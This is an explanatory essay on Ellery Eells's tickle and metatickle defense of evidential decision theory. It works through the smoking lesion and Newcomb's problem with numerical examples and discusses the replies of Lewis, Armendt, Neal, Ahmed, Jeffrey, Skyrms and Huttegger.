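# Ellery Eells's tickle defense of evidential decision theory and its use in AI alignment debates

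## Ellery Eells and the problem he set out to solve

Decision theory is the study of how a rational agent should choose between acts when she is unsure of their outcomes. Two rules have competed since the 1970s. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility conditional on performing it, that is, the act she would be gladdest to learn she had done. Under causal decision theory (CDT), she chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. The two rules usually agree, but they can disagree about symptomatic acts, which are evidence of a good or bad condition without causing it. EDT seems to go wrong in these cases because it seems to require people to give up harmless pleasures to avoid bad news about themselves. The tickle defense defends EDT against this objection. The American philosopher Ellery Eells developed it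 into the metatickle defense.

Eells (1953–2006) wrote his doctoral dissertation at Berkeley under Charles Chihara and later taught philosophy at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The dissertation, finished in 1980, was about Newcomb's paradox, the puzzle that started the dispute between evidential and causal decision theory. It grew into his 1982 book, *Rational Decision and Causality*, according to the book's preface. His 1984 paper "Metatickles and the Dynamics of Deliberation" added a model of how an agent's probabilities change as she deliberates. His other major book, *Probabilistic Causality* (1991), is about causation itself.

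Eells's *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982) took an unusual position for its time. Critics of EDT such as David Lewis and Brian Skyrms argued that it gives the wrong answer in Newcomb's paradox and in a family of more everyday cases, and that the calculation of expected utility therefore needs to include some causal notion. Eells agreed with them about which acts are right, but denied that EDT, which he called the principle of maximizing conditional expected utility, recommends the wrong ones. He held that once a rational agent's evidence includes knowledge of her own beliefs and desires, EDT gives the same answers as CDT and needs no causal amendment. Part of the attraction is that, if Eells is right, a theory of rational choice can do without an account of causation, which philosophers have never agreed on.

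### Two ways to weigh an act

Eells introduced expected utility with an example he adapted from Richard Jeffrey, whose *The Logic of Decision* (1965) is the classic statement of EDT. A dinner guest must bring wine but has forgotten whether the hosts plan to serve chicken (probability 0.6) or beef (0.4). White wine is worth 10 with chicken and −10 with beef; red is worth 0 with chicken and 10 with beef. Multiplying each value by its probability and adding gives 2 for white and 4 for red, so the guest should bring red. Now suppose the hosts tend to choose the meal to suit the wine, so that chicken has probability 0.9 if the guest brings white and 0.3 if the guest brings red. The expected utility is then 8 for white and 7 for red, so the guest should bring white.

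So the probabilities have to depend on the act. The quarrel is over what kind of dependence counts. For EDT it is ordinary conditional probability:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × D(S & A)

Here A is an act, the sum runs over the possible states of the world S, D(S & A) is how desirable it is to do A when S holds, and P(S | A) is the probability of S given that the agent does A, defined as P(S & A) / P(A). For CDT, in the version that Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1978, it is the probability of a conditional:

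U(A) = Σ P(if I did A, S would hold) × D(S & A)

Gibbard and Harper, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, took V to measure an act's value as news and U to measure how well it serves the agent's goals. With the obliging hosts, V and U come out the same, since the bottle really does influence the menu. But where the act has no influence over S, the probability that S would hold if the agent did A is just the probability of S, and the causal formula shrinks to the one that Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, sets beside the evidential one:

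U(A) = Σ P(S) × D(S & A)

All the trouble comes from cases in which P(S | A) differs from P(S) although A does nothing to S.

### Common causes and screening off

An act can carry information about something it does not affect, usually because the two share a common cause. For example, a fall in air pressure makes the mercury in a barometer drop and soon afterwards causes a storm. The dropping mercury is good evidence of a storm, but nobody could prevent the storm by holding the mercury up.

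Hans Reichenbach, in a book that came out in 1956 after his death, gave the probabilistic mark of this arrangement. A fact C screens off A from E if, once C is known, A carries no further information about E. In symbols, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) sets out:

P(E | A & C) = P(E | C)

Someone who knows that the pressure has fallen learns nothing more about the weather from the barometer. If the absence of the cause also screens off the two effects from each other, and the cause makes each effect more likely, the three form what Reichenbach called a conjunctive fork. Eells's 1982 defense assumed that common causes and their effects form such forks, as he later said in *Common Causes and Decision Theory* (1986), written with his Madison colleague Elliott Sober.

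Screening off can also happen along a chain, where C lies between A and E. For example, HIV infection screens off the later illness from the way a person caught the virus. To tell which structure is at work, we therefore need some knowledge of what causes what, in addition to the equation.

### The smoking lesion

The best-known everyday case involves a smoker instead of a barometer. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), credit this smoking lesion problem to Skyrms and add numbers to it. They imagine a world where smoking is harmless and is correlated with lung cancer only because an arterial lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. Fatal cancer strikes 99% of people with the lesion and 1% of those without it. An agent must decide whether to smoke without knowing whether she has the lesion. She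 values smoking at $1,000 and avoiding death from cancer at $1,000,000.

Those figures are not enough to determine how strong the evidence from smoking is, so this example adds an invented population. Half the people have a strong desire to smoke. Of these, 90% have the lesion, compared with 10% of everyone else. Seven in eight of those with the strong desire smoke, compared with one in eight of the rest. The lesion affects smoking only through the desire, so among people with the same desire, the lesion is equally common in smokers and abstainers.

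Because the two halves are the same size, seven in eight smokers have the strong desire. The share of smokers with the lesion is therefore 7/8 × 90% + 1/8 × 10%, or 80%. Among people who refrain it is 20%. The chances of cancer follow:

P(cancer | smoke) = 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.794

P(cancer | refrain) = 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.206

Plain EDT, by which is meant EDT applied to these statistics by an agent who knows nothing more about herself, gives:

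V(smoke) = $1,000 + 0.206 × $1,000,000 = $207,000

V(refrain) = 0.794 × $1,000,000 = $794,000

She refrains, and by a wide margin. For CDT the question is what smoking would do to her chance of cancer, and the answer is nothing. Half the population has the lesion, so her chance of cancer is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01, which is 0.5 whichever act she chooses:

U(smoke) = $1,000 + 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $501,000

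U(refrain) = 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000

She smokes. The margin is only $1,000, but it does not depend on the invented population, because a different chance of cancer would change both figures by the same amount.

Plain EDT is hard to defend here. Among people with the lesion, smokers can expect $11,000 and abstainers $10,000. Among people without it, the figures are $991,000 and $990,000. Smokers do better in both groups, and they do worse on average only because so many more of them have the lesion. Statisticians call this common problem confounding. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) distinguishes two easily confused quantities. The first is the difference in average utility between people who actually smoke and people who don't, and the second is the difference between everyone smoking and no one smoking. In the invented population, the first quantity,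 which plain EDT has the agent act on, is −$587,000, and the second is +$1,000.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the older case, which divides people far more, and Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor with an excellent record has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted she would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

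Huttegger supposes that each choice makes it 90% likely that the predictor foresaw it. Taking one box then has an evidential value of 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, and taking both has 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000, so EDT seems to favor one box. But the opaque box is already either full or empty, and in both cases the two boxes together hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. This is an argument from dominance, the principle that an agent should take the act that turns out better in every state if the choice does not influence which state holds. CDT also recommends taking both boxes, whatever the probability that the opaque box is full.

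Gibbard and Harper argued that a consistent agent must treat the two problems alike, either smoking and taking both boxes or refraining and taking one. In each problem, something the agent cannot now influence (the lesion or the prediction) has settled whether she gets the $1,000,000, and she then decides whether to take a sure $1,000 as well. Many accounts of Newcomb's problem also suppose that the predictor works from some fact about the agent's mind that leads to her choice. That fact is then a common cause of the prediction and the choice, much as the lesion is a common cause of the cancer and the smoking.

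The parallel created a problem for defenders of EDT, because many people are inclined to take one box but hardly anyone thinks the smoker should refrain. Eells accepted the parallel and wanted the causal answer in both cases. Yudkowsky and Soares reject it because a follower of CDT would treat the two cases differently if she could commit in advance. Before the prediction, she would gladly bind herself to take one box, because her commitment would cause the predictor to fill the box. She would refuse to bind herself never to smoke, because that would do nothing about the lesion. This shows that the problems differ before the prediction is made. The two sides dispute whether they still differ once the boxes are filled, and a follower of CDT can accept everything in this test and still take both boxes.

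### What Eells meant by a cause

Eells argued in one book that rational choice needs no causal machinery, then wrote his next, *Probabilistic Causality* (1991), about causation. He saw the two subjects as continuous. In the preface, he wrote that Newcomb's problem illustrates how one factor's "average" probabilistic significance for another can differ from its causal significance, and that separating the two requires much the same techniques in both fields.

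The core definition of the 1991 book is a repair to a simple idea. The simple idea is that a cause makes its effect more probable: P(E | C) > P(E | not-C). Barometers refute it, and so does the lesion, because in the invented population smoking goes with a rise in the chance of cancer from 0.206 to 0.794 and causes none of it. The repair is to make the comparison with the other causes of the effect held fixed. Call each combination of those other causes, present or absent, a background context B. Then C is a cause of E in a population only if

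P(E | C & B) > P(E | not-C & B)

for every context B found in that population. Smoking fails at once. Among people with the lesion the chance of cancer is 0.99 whether they smoke or not, and among people without it 0.01. The lesion passes, because the story contains no other cause of cancer to hold fixed and the lesion lifts the chance from 0.01 to 0.99.

The word "every" drew fire. John Dupré had attacked the requirement in 1984 and did so again in a reply to Eells, *Probabilistic causality* (1990), under the name of the "contextual unanimity thesis". It does look too strict. If a rare gene made real-world cigarettes protective for the few people who carried it, the definition would imply that smoking does not cause cancer in any population that included them. Dupré proposed averaging over the contexts instead, weighting each by how common it is:

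Σ P(E | C & B) × P(B) > Σ P(E | not-C & B) × P(B)

Eells kept unanimity as his test for a cause. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that in his book he also offered the difference between these two sums as a measure of what he called the "Average Degree of Causal Significance".

In the lesion case, the two tests give the same result, since both sums equal 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5. This is also the figure used for CDT above, because Skyrms's version of CDT uses unconditional probabilities to average over contexts the agent cannot influence. Plain EDT differs only in that the weights depend on the act, changing from 0.5 to 0.8 for a smoker and 0.2 for an abstainer.

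This account concerns what Eells called type-level causation, such as whether smoking causes cancer in a population. He treated whether one person's smoking caused that person's cancer as a separate question and gave a theory of it in the book's last chapter. Later work has moved away from this approach and toward causal diagrams. Weinberger argues in *The Red Herring of Probability Raising* that the emphasis on probability raising came from not yet having an adequate theory of confounding. That is a fair criticism of the definition as a theory of what causation is, since nobody can list the background contexts without already knowing what else causes the effect. It does not affect the verdict on the lesion case, because the story supplies the causal facts.

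The smoker knows that the lesion causes the cancer, but unlike the reader of the story, she cannot hold the lesion fixed, because she cannot see whether she has it. Eells claimed in 1982 that she can instead hold fixed her own beliefs and desires, which she has access to, and that this is enough.

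## Why knowing your own desires should remove the bad news

The smoker who followed plain EDT used only statistics about the whole population. But she also knows whether she has a strong desire to smoke, and under EDT, an agent's probabilities should be based on everything she knows. Eells was already relying on this point in a 1981 article. The statistician Radford Neal (2026) recounts in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that Eells distinguished an agent's beliefs about a randomly selected person from her beliefs about the particular person deciding, and held that only her beliefs about the decider matter to the choice.

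Suppose, then, that the smoker notices a strong craving. In the invented population, 90% of people with the strong desire have the lesion, so before she does anything her chance of cancer is:

P(cancer | desire) = 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892

This is terrible news, but she has it already. Among people who share her craving, smokers and abstainers have the lesion equally often, so her chance of cancer stays at 89.2% whichever act she chooses:

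V(smoke) = $1,000 + 0.108 × $1,000,000 = $109,000

V(refrain) = 0.108 × $1,000,000 = $108,000

EDT now recommends smoking, by the same $1,000 margin as CDT. If she notices that she has no strong craving, her chance of cancer is 10.8% whether or not she smokes, and smoking is still better by whatever pleasure she would get from it. Plain EDT favored refraining only because it left her craving out of the calculation.

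A felt sign of this kind is called a tickle. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, traces the name to an imagined agent facing Newcomb's problem whose left little finger tickles exactly when the opaque box is full. The smoker's craving is weaker evidence, since one in ten people who have it lack the lesion. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the lesion determines whether the agent likes smoking, so an agent who knows she likes it can conclude that she has the lesion. Their evidential agent still refrains from smoking, because they model her beliefs by relabeling Newcomb's problem and give her no separate knowledge of her own tastes.

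### From a craving to a metatickle

People can feel a craving, but nothing guarantees that every common cause will produce a feeling. Eells argued that a rational agent always has a substitute, which is her knowledge of her own beliefs and desires. This is the metatickle. His argument, on pages 139 to 147 of the 1982 book, has four premises:

1. A common cause leads a rational agent to a symptomatic act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act look best.
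2. The common cause has no influence on which decision rule she uses.
3. She believes that both of these things are true.
4. By the time she chooses, she knows what her beliefs and desires are.

The third premise is needed because EDT uses the agent's own probabilities, so the argument depends on how she thinks the lesion works, even if she is wrong. The premise also gives her some causal beliefs. EDT can allow this even though it is meant to do without causation, because those beliefs only help to set her probabilities, as any other evidence would, and the formula for V still has no causal term.

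Khan derives the result for a gene that causes both lung cancer and a liking for cigarettes. Let C be the presence of the gene, A the act of smoking, S the cancer, and T a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires. If the gene can affect smoking only through T, then among people with exactly her beliefs and desires, carriers are no more likely to smoke than anyone else:

P(A | T & C) = P(A | T & not-C)

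The agent knows her beliefs and desires, so for her P(T) = 1 and T can drop out:

P(A | C) = P(A | not-C)

Probabilistic independence runs in both directions. If the gene makes smoking no more likely, smoking makes the gene no more likely:

P(C | A) = P(C | not-A)

Smoking was evidence of cancer only because it was evidence of the gene. So, for this agent, it is no longer evidence of cancer:

P(S | A & T) = P(S | T)

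The metatickle screens off the act from the cancer. The conditional probabilities in the formula for V therefore equal the unconditional ones in the formula for U, so the two rules recommend the same act.

The last step also requires that, in the story, someone who knew whether she had the gene would learn nothing more about cancer from her smoking. In 1982 Eells used his assumption about conjunctive forks to guarantee this, but he and Sober later dropped that assumption. On their account, the defense requires an assumption about rational deliberation but none about the nature of causality.

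### Slips between choosing and doing

If an agent's beliefs, desires and decision rule completely settle what she does, and she knows all of them, she can be certain which act she will perform. The other act then has probability zero, and probabilities conditional on it are undefined because calculating them would mean dividing by zero. EDT can therefore compare the two acts only if she gives each a probability above zero.

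One way to leave room is to admit that people slip. A smoker may resolve to abstain and then find a lit cigarette in her hand. The philosopher Brad Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, argued that Eells's defense therefore needs a further premise. Knowledge of one's beliefs and desires screens off the lesion from one's choice, but EDT ranks acts. To get from choices to acts, the slips have to be symmetric:

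P(A & choose not-A & T & C) = P(not-A & choose A & T & C)

In words, whether or not she has the lesion, she must be as likely to smoke after choosing to abstain as to abstain after choosing to smoke. Now suppose the lesion also makes people's hands stray toward the packet. Smoking is then evidence of the lesion again, and studying her desires won't help her, because they don't cause the slip. In Armendt's own example, which he took from Bas van Fraassen, two prisoners are each deciding whether to inform on the other, and their slips are correlated.

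Eells and Sober replied that an agent who thinks her act will follow the correlation however she deliberates should not regard her situation as a problem for decision theory. To the extent that she thinks this, they argued, a wrong answer from EDT counts little against the theory. Armendt objected that slips can be biased without making deliberation pointless, and he seems right. If the pleasure of smoking is worth $1,000 and cancer is a $1,000,000 loss, EDT recommends refraining as soon as smoking raises the chance of cancer by more than a tenth of a percentage point. A very slight bias in the slips could raise it that much while leaving the agent in almost complete control of what she does.

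A better reply is that the agent should rank her choices and treat slips as possible outcomes of them. Armendt grants for the sake of argument that her choice carries no information about the lesion once she knows her beliefs and desires. EDT applied to choices would then recommend choosing to smoke.

### Agents who do not know their own minds

David Lewis accepted more of the defense than most critics did. In "Causal Decision Theory" (1981), he agreed that a Newcomb problem cannot arise for a fully rational agent if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought that decision theory should also tell partly rational agents what to do. In the passage that Huttegger quotes, Lewis says an agent may be only partly rational because something besides her beliefs and desires influences her choice, or because she cannot "quite tell the strengths" of those beliefs and desires before she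 acts.

A little doubt about the strength of her own desire is enough to bring the smoker's problem back. Suppose she is 99% sure her desire counts as strong, and expects to behave like other people with the same desire. If she smokes, she becomes slightly surer that the desire is strong. If she refrains, she becomes less sure, and her estimated chance of cancer falls from about 88% to 84%. Refraining is then worth about $160,000 to her and smoking about $110,000, so EDT again recommends refraining. In the invented population, EDT recommends smoking to a person with a strong desire only if she puts the chance that it isn't strong below about one in 5,400, while CDT recommends smoking however unsure she is.

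Huttegger replies that Lewis's complaint applies to any theory of rational choice. CDT, for example, requires the agent to weigh every relevant hypothesis about what causes what, and most people cannot do that either. He thinks theories should be compared in their best versions, and that whether real people can use them is a separate question. He adds that a theory can guide an agent only if she has access to the probabilities and desirabilities it takes as inputs, though this access need not be conscious. He cites the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who pointed out that if people can have unconscious beliefs, they can also have unconscious beliefs about their beliefs.

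This answer works well if the question is whether the two theories agree for an ideal agent, but less well for someone who wants advice. Both theories need inputs, but EDT is more sensitive to mistakes in them. If the smoker misjudges the strength of her craving, and with it her chance of cancer, CDT will still give her the right recommendation. EDT will give her the wrong one unless her self-knowledge is nearly perfect. Eells did not claim otherwise. In a 1985 passage quoted in *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (1986), he says that EDT gives correct prescriptions if the decision maker appropriately "monitors" her deliberation, which includes knowing what she believes and desires.

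No amount of monitoring would be enough for Lewis's other partly rational agent, whose choices depend on something besides her beliefs and desires. Huttegger concedes that the two theories can disagree about her. He says that an agent acts with "integrity" if her choice rests only on her credences, her utilities and a decision rule that she regards as correct. An agent who believes that hidden factors also influence her choice does not see herself as acting with integrity, and he thinks this is a problem for her under either theory. If she follows CDT, she may smoke, but she must still think that something other than her reasons is partly responsible for her choice.

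Even for ideal agents, the defense does not remove every disagreement between EDT and CDT. In *Non-dominance, third person and non-action newcomb problems, and metatickles*, Jordan Howard Sobel (1991) found it plausible that ideal agents who attend to their metatickles would never face the kind of Newcomb problem in which the two rules lead to different acts. But he argued that conflicts remain in some problems where neither act is better in every state, and that the two kinds of agent would hope for different things when someone else is choosing. For example, a mother who knows her own mind perfectly may know nothing about her son's cravings. If he smokes, that is still bad news for her about his health, so EDT's standard implies that she should hope he abstains, even though smoking would do him no harm.

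### A lesion that affects the decision rule

Knowing one's desires would not remove the bad news if the lesion affected how people reason about what to do rather than how much they want cigarettes. Nozick discussed a cause of this kind in 1969, but Eells excluded it. He held that rational people with the same probabilities and desirabilities will choose the same act whether or not they have the lesion, because calling them rational already specifies which decision rule they use. In a passage Khan quotes, Eells added that whatever made the agent rational, such as her training and genetic make-up, will have an "overwhelming" influence compared with the common cause.

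Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), gave a different reason, which Neal quotes. A realistic lesion would cause smoking among all kinds of people, including those who have never heard that smoking is correlated with cancer. EDT and CDT give those people the same advice, so switching them from one rule to the other would not change whether they smoke. The lesion must therefore work through something else, and Ahmed thought the obvious candidates were desires and beliefs.

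Neal answers Ahmed with a story in which everybody has heard of the correlation. People once mistakenly believed that smoking and cancer were correlated and that neither caused the other. Everyone wanted to smoke, though much less than they wanted to avoid cancer. Some smoked and others didn't. Researchers later found that a correlation had appeared, and a randomized trial showed that smoking was harmless. Interviews revealed no difference between smokers and abstainers in their beliefs or desires. The only explanation left is that a lesion causes cancer and also inclines people toward a rule, such as CDT, that recommends smoking.

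If the lesion is as common among this story's smokers and abstainers as among those in the invented population, EDT gives the same figures as plain EDT did and recommends refraining. The agent can't learn whether she has the lesion by examining her desires, because they are the same as everyone else's. Neal admits that the story is implausible, but thinks it is not much more so than the usual one.

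His answer to Eells is that the argument requires everyone involved to be right about decision theory, when we can normally assume only that they are trying to be. Whichever side is correct about Newcomb's problem, many intelligent people have been wrong about it for decades. This seems to me the better of his two answers. Eells could insist that a lesion never changes the rule of a truly rational person, and that may be true by definition. But the agent has to believe that the lesion did not affect her rule. In Neal's story, people with and without the lesion all feel sure that they are reasoning correctly, so her confidence is no evidence that she is.

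An evidentialist might try to extend the agent's self-knowledge to her decision rule. Suppose she knows that she follows EDT. Most people who follow it lack the lesion, so she has this good news before she acts. If smoking would not change this evidence about the lesion, EDT tells her to smoke. But then self-aware followers of EDT would smoke just as followers of CDT do, and the lesion could not produce the correlation by changing which of the two rules such people follow. The correlation would have to come from people who did not know which rule they were following or did not use that knowledge.

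Ahmed's own work gives a reason to doubt that knowing the rule is enough. In his version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each decide whether to take $1,000, and each also receives $1,000,000 if the other leaves the $1,000. Ahmed supposes that one player, Alice, thinks she shares a "chancy mechanism of deliberation" with her partner. She may know her beliefs, her desires and even her inclinations while she deliberates, but not where they will lead, and "she can only find out about that by deciding what to do." So her decision is still evidence about her partner's.

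Neal finds it odd that Ahmed allows a cause to work through deliberation here after calling this absurd in the lesion case. The two positions can be reconciled, since a lesion has to explain why all sorts of people smoke, while the similarity between two players only has to matter in the game they are playing. But then Ahmed excludes Neal's lesion because it is unrealistic, and he has no general argument that a common cause cannot work through deliberation.

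### Whether the craving spoils the test

Neal thinks that one should smoke in his version too. He asks whether anyone who noticed that rational deciders get cancer more often than others would try to avoid cancer by deciding irrationally. He acknowledges that a committed evidentialist might refrain, and he is less sure than in the ordinary case that abstainers "could have done better", since people without the lesion would need an unusual effort to reason their way to smoking. So the two rules do give different answers in his case, but it lacks the near-universal agreement that made the original example so damaging to EDT.

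He also suspects that the tickle defense is "too clever" to explain why people think the smoker should smoke. Perhaps they apply CDT intuitively, and evidentialists find a way to reach the same answer afterward. He is probably right about the psychology, because few people who hear the example stop to ask whether the smoker has noticed a craving. But Eells did not need to explain people's intuitions. His critics said that EDT gives the smoker bad advice, and he only had to show that it doesn't.

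Ahmed further concludes from the defense that an agent who can sense whether she has the tickle is not in a real smoking lesion problem, meaning one that could help show whether EDT or CDT is correct (page 99 of his book, as paraphrased by Neal). This concedes Eells's point about the ordinary case, but it also makes that case useless as a test. A case can count against one of two rules only if they recommend different acts, and both recommend smoking once the smoker has noticed her craving.

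The concession helps Ahmed more than Eells. Ahmed believes that EDT and CDT conflict in Newcomb's problem and that EDT is right there, so he is happy to set the smoking lesion aside. Eells wanted the two theories to agree whenever a rational agent has to choose, and one case of agreement cannot establish that. Agreement in the smoking lesion also gives no reason to prefer EDT, since CDT makes the same recommendation even if the agent does not know about the craving.

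A critic can restore the conflict by stipulating that smoking remains evidence of the lesion even after the agent accounts for everything she knows about herself. EDT then recommends refraining. But the critic has to explain how the lesion would make this true, whether through slips, poor self-knowledge or the decision rule, and can no longer assume that people will judge this case as they judge the familiar one. Newcomb's problem nearly meets this stipulation without changes. Everyone wants the money and knows how the boxes were filled, so, as Neal points out, whether people take one box or both must depend on their decision rules or how well they apply them.

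## Newcomb's problem and the course of deliberation

Newcomb's problem is harder for the tickle defense than the smoking lesion, because nobody feels anything like a craving for one box. But if Eells's premises hold here too, an agent who knows her own beliefs and desires already has whatever information about the prediction her choice would have given her. Let M be the claim that the million is in the opaque box, and T her metatickle. M then has the same probability, m, whichever act she performs:

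P(M | one box & T) = P(M | both boxes & T) = m

V(one box) = m × $1,000,000

V(both boxes) = m × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Given T, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one, whatever m is. Under plain EDT, with a 90% reliable predictor, taking one box is worth $900,000 and taking both is worth $101,000. Suppose T makes her 90% sure that the predictor expected her to take both. Taking both is still worth $101,000 to her, but taking one is worth $100,000, because it is no longer a sign that the money is there. Eells counted this agreement with CDT as a success, though Yudkowsky later held it against the defense.

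It is less clear what T could consist of, since everyone in Newcomb's problem wants the money and knows the rules. Huttegger complains that Eells's basic argument doesn't specify whether the metatickle describes the attitudes an agent starts with or those she acquires by thinking. The difference matters because thinking can change how much evidence her act provides. Suppose she starts out believing the predictor's statistics, follows EDT, and knows both facts about herself. She can work out that she will take one box, so she becomes confident that the million is there. Her act would now add little to that confidence, so taking both boxes looks better. But to change her mind, she must first become unsure what she will do, and while she is unsure, her act is again evidence about whether the million is there.

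### Jeffrey's final beliefs

Richard Jeffrey's version of the defense, from 1981, needs no common cause. In a passage that Huttegger quotes, Jeffrey says his choice rests on "my final credence and desirability functions" rather than the ones he began with. At the start of deliberation, an agent's act is evidence about the box. By the end, she knows what she has decided, and carrying out the decision gives her almost no further evidence about the box.

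Jeffrey turned this idea into a rule called ratificationism, with the slogan "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen." An option is ratifiable if, supposing the agent finally chooses it, performing it is at least as desirable as performing any alternative. Suppose the agent finally chooses one box, the predictor is 90% reliable, and her act gives no evidence about the prediction beyond what her decision gives. Taking one box then has an expected value of $900,000 and taking both has an expected value of $901,000, so one-boxing is not ratifiable. If she finally chooses both boxes, taking both has an expected value of $101,000 and taking one has an expected value of $100,000, so two-boxing is ratifiable.

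Jeffrey had given the rule up by 1983, as Sobel recounts in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*. He changed his mind because of van Fraassen's case of two prisoners whose slips in carrying out their decisions are correlated. Each prisoner's act is then evidence about the other's even after he knows his own decision, so under the rule he should keep silent, whereas Jeffrey was sure he should confess. Sobel thought the case was far-fetched but possible, which was enough to count against the rule. The slips would have to come from something like a stroke or a secretly administered truth drug, and it is hard to see why one prisoner should have a stroke exactly when the other does.

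The Prisoner's Dilemma in which Alice and her partner share a chancy process of deliberation is a more serious threat to both versions of the defense. Let r be Alice's probability that her partner will do whatever she does. With the same payoffs as before:

V(leave) = r × $1,000,000

V(take) = (1 − r) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

EDT recommends leaving the money once r exceeds 0.5005, so it disagrees with CDT even when the resemblance is only slightly better than a coin toss. Nothing Alice knows before she decides can screen off her decision from her partner's, because her decision depends partly on chance. An agent would be in the same position if a predictor's forecast came from a process like her own. In *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Ahmed places the Prisoner's Dilemma among realistic cases, but he calls Newcomb's problem "science-fictional" in a passage that Neal quotes.

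Jeffrey could answer that once Alice has decided, her act gives her no further evidence about her partner. That is true, but she needs to know which decision to reach, and each possible decision is still evidence about what her partner will do. Ratificationism selects the decision she could stand by after making it, while EDT selects the one that would be the best news, and here the two differ. Evidentialists also cannot combine Jeffrey's answer with the best reply to Armendt's biased slips, which was to rank choices instead of acts. If the agent is ranking choices, her choice cannot also be the fact that does the screening off.

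### Skyrms's model

Whether deliberation gets rid of the correlation in Newcomb's problem depends on how deliberation works. In 1982 Brian Skyrms described a model of it that Huttegger reconstructs. Let p be the agent's current probability that she will end up taking both boxes. She deliberates in a loop:

1. She treats p as evidence about the prediction and updates her probabilities for what is in the opaque box.
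2. She recalculates the expected utility of each act.
3. She expects to do whatever looks best at the end, and her current figures are her best estimate of her final ones, so she raises p if taking both boxes now looks better and lowers it if taking one does.
4. The new p is further evidence about the prediction, so she goes through the loop again.

Which act looks better depends on the gap between two conditional probabilities of the million:

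gap = P(M | one box) − P(M | both boxes)

V(both boxes) − V(one box) = $1,000 − gap × $1,000,000

The acts tie when the gap is 0.001. With a larger gap one box looks better, and with a smaller gap both boxes do.

If the gap stayed at 0.8, as it does for an agent who learns nothing about herself except which act she is likely to choose, p would fall toward zero and she would take one box. Skyrms made an assumption more favorable to Eells, that the gap shrinks continuously to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. He reasoned that an agent who is almost certain what she will do learns almost nothing from doing it.

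Suppose the gap is 3.2 × p × (1 − p), a formula invented for illustration. The gap is then 0.8 when the agent is evenly divided (p = 0.5), which matches a 90% reliable predictor, and zero when p is 0 or 1.

| Probability p of taking both boxes | Gap | Act that looks better | Change in p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.00032 | Both boxes, by $680 | Rises |
| 0.001 | 0.0032 | One box, by about $2,200 | Falls |
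| 0.5 | 0.8 | One box, by $799,000 | Falls |
| 0.999 | 0.0032 | One box, by about $2,200 | Falls |
| 0.9999 | 0.00032 | Both boxes, by $680 | Rises |

The acts tie when p, the agent's probability of taking both boxes, is near 0.0003 or 0.9997. An agent who starts out evenly divided becomes more confident that she will take one box until p reaches about 0.0003, where she stops. If p fell further, taking both boxes would look better and p would rise again, and if p rose above that point, it would fall back. She ends up taking both boxes only if she starts out more than 99.97% sure that she will. From almost any other start she stalls at the lower tie, where, in Skyrms's words, she is "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts."

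The figure of 0.0003 depends on the invented formula, but deliberation would stall under any formula in which the gap begins well above 0.001 and shrinks continuously to zero. The gap must then pass through 0.001, and deliberation halts when it does. A follower of CDT does not stall in this model, because taking both boxes looks $1,000 better to her at every value of p.

Huttegger notes that where the acts tie, EDT and CDT still disagree, because both acts are arguably permissible under EDT, whereas CDT forbids taking one box. This understates the problem for Eells, because the stalled agent is also 99.97% sure that she will take one box. If her forecast is accurate, she will almost always do so, and this is the choice Eells was trying to show that EDT does not recommend.

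### Eells's appeal to urgency

Eells (1984), in *Metatickles and the dynamics of deliberation*, kept the assumption that the gap vanishes as the agent becomes certain, but replaced Skyrms's account of how p changes. In his model the agent calculates, leans toward an act, recalculates in light of that leaning, and goes on adjusting. She may also feel some urgency to decide, and the more urgent the matter is to her, the more she avoids remaining undecided late in deliberation. Eells thought it natural that p would be very close to 0 or 1 at the moment of choice. Her act would then give her almost no new information, and EDT would favor taking both boxes.

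Urgency alone does not clearly lead the stalled agent in the illustration to take both boxes. She is already very close to taking one box, so if she simply hurried, she would probably take it. Huttegger also doubts that urgency is enough. A sudden change of mind would help more, and Khan notes that Eells's model, unlike Skyrms's, does not require p to change continuously. Suppose an agent at p = 0.0001 sees that taking both boxes looks better by $680 and at once becomes 99.99% sure of taking both. She has skipped the middle range in which her act is informative, and she has no reason to go back. But the result then depends on how large her changes of mind are, which EDT does not settle.

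Huttegger objects that Eells has in effect proposed a new decision theory. An agent's impatience appears in neither her probabilities nor the value she places on outcomes, so two agents could agree on both and still choose differently because one was in a hurry. The objection is fair, since Eells meant the metatickle to defend EDT by giving the agent better information, without amending the theory.

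### When the correlation keeps fading

Huttegger keeps Skyrms's account of how p changes but rejects the assumption that the gap depends on p. Skyrms had treated deliberation as over once the agent is certain what she will do. But an agent can finish thinking while still undecided, and in Skyrms's model her act can still be correlated with the million at that point, which the metatickle was meant to prevent.

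In the new model, the two conditional probabilities of the million change on their own during deliberation. As long as P(M | one box) is higher, it falls and P(M | both boxes) rises. Once they are equal, they stay equal. Huttegger calls this the independence dynamics. It represents an agent who keeps learning about her own inclinations, so her act gives her less and less new information.

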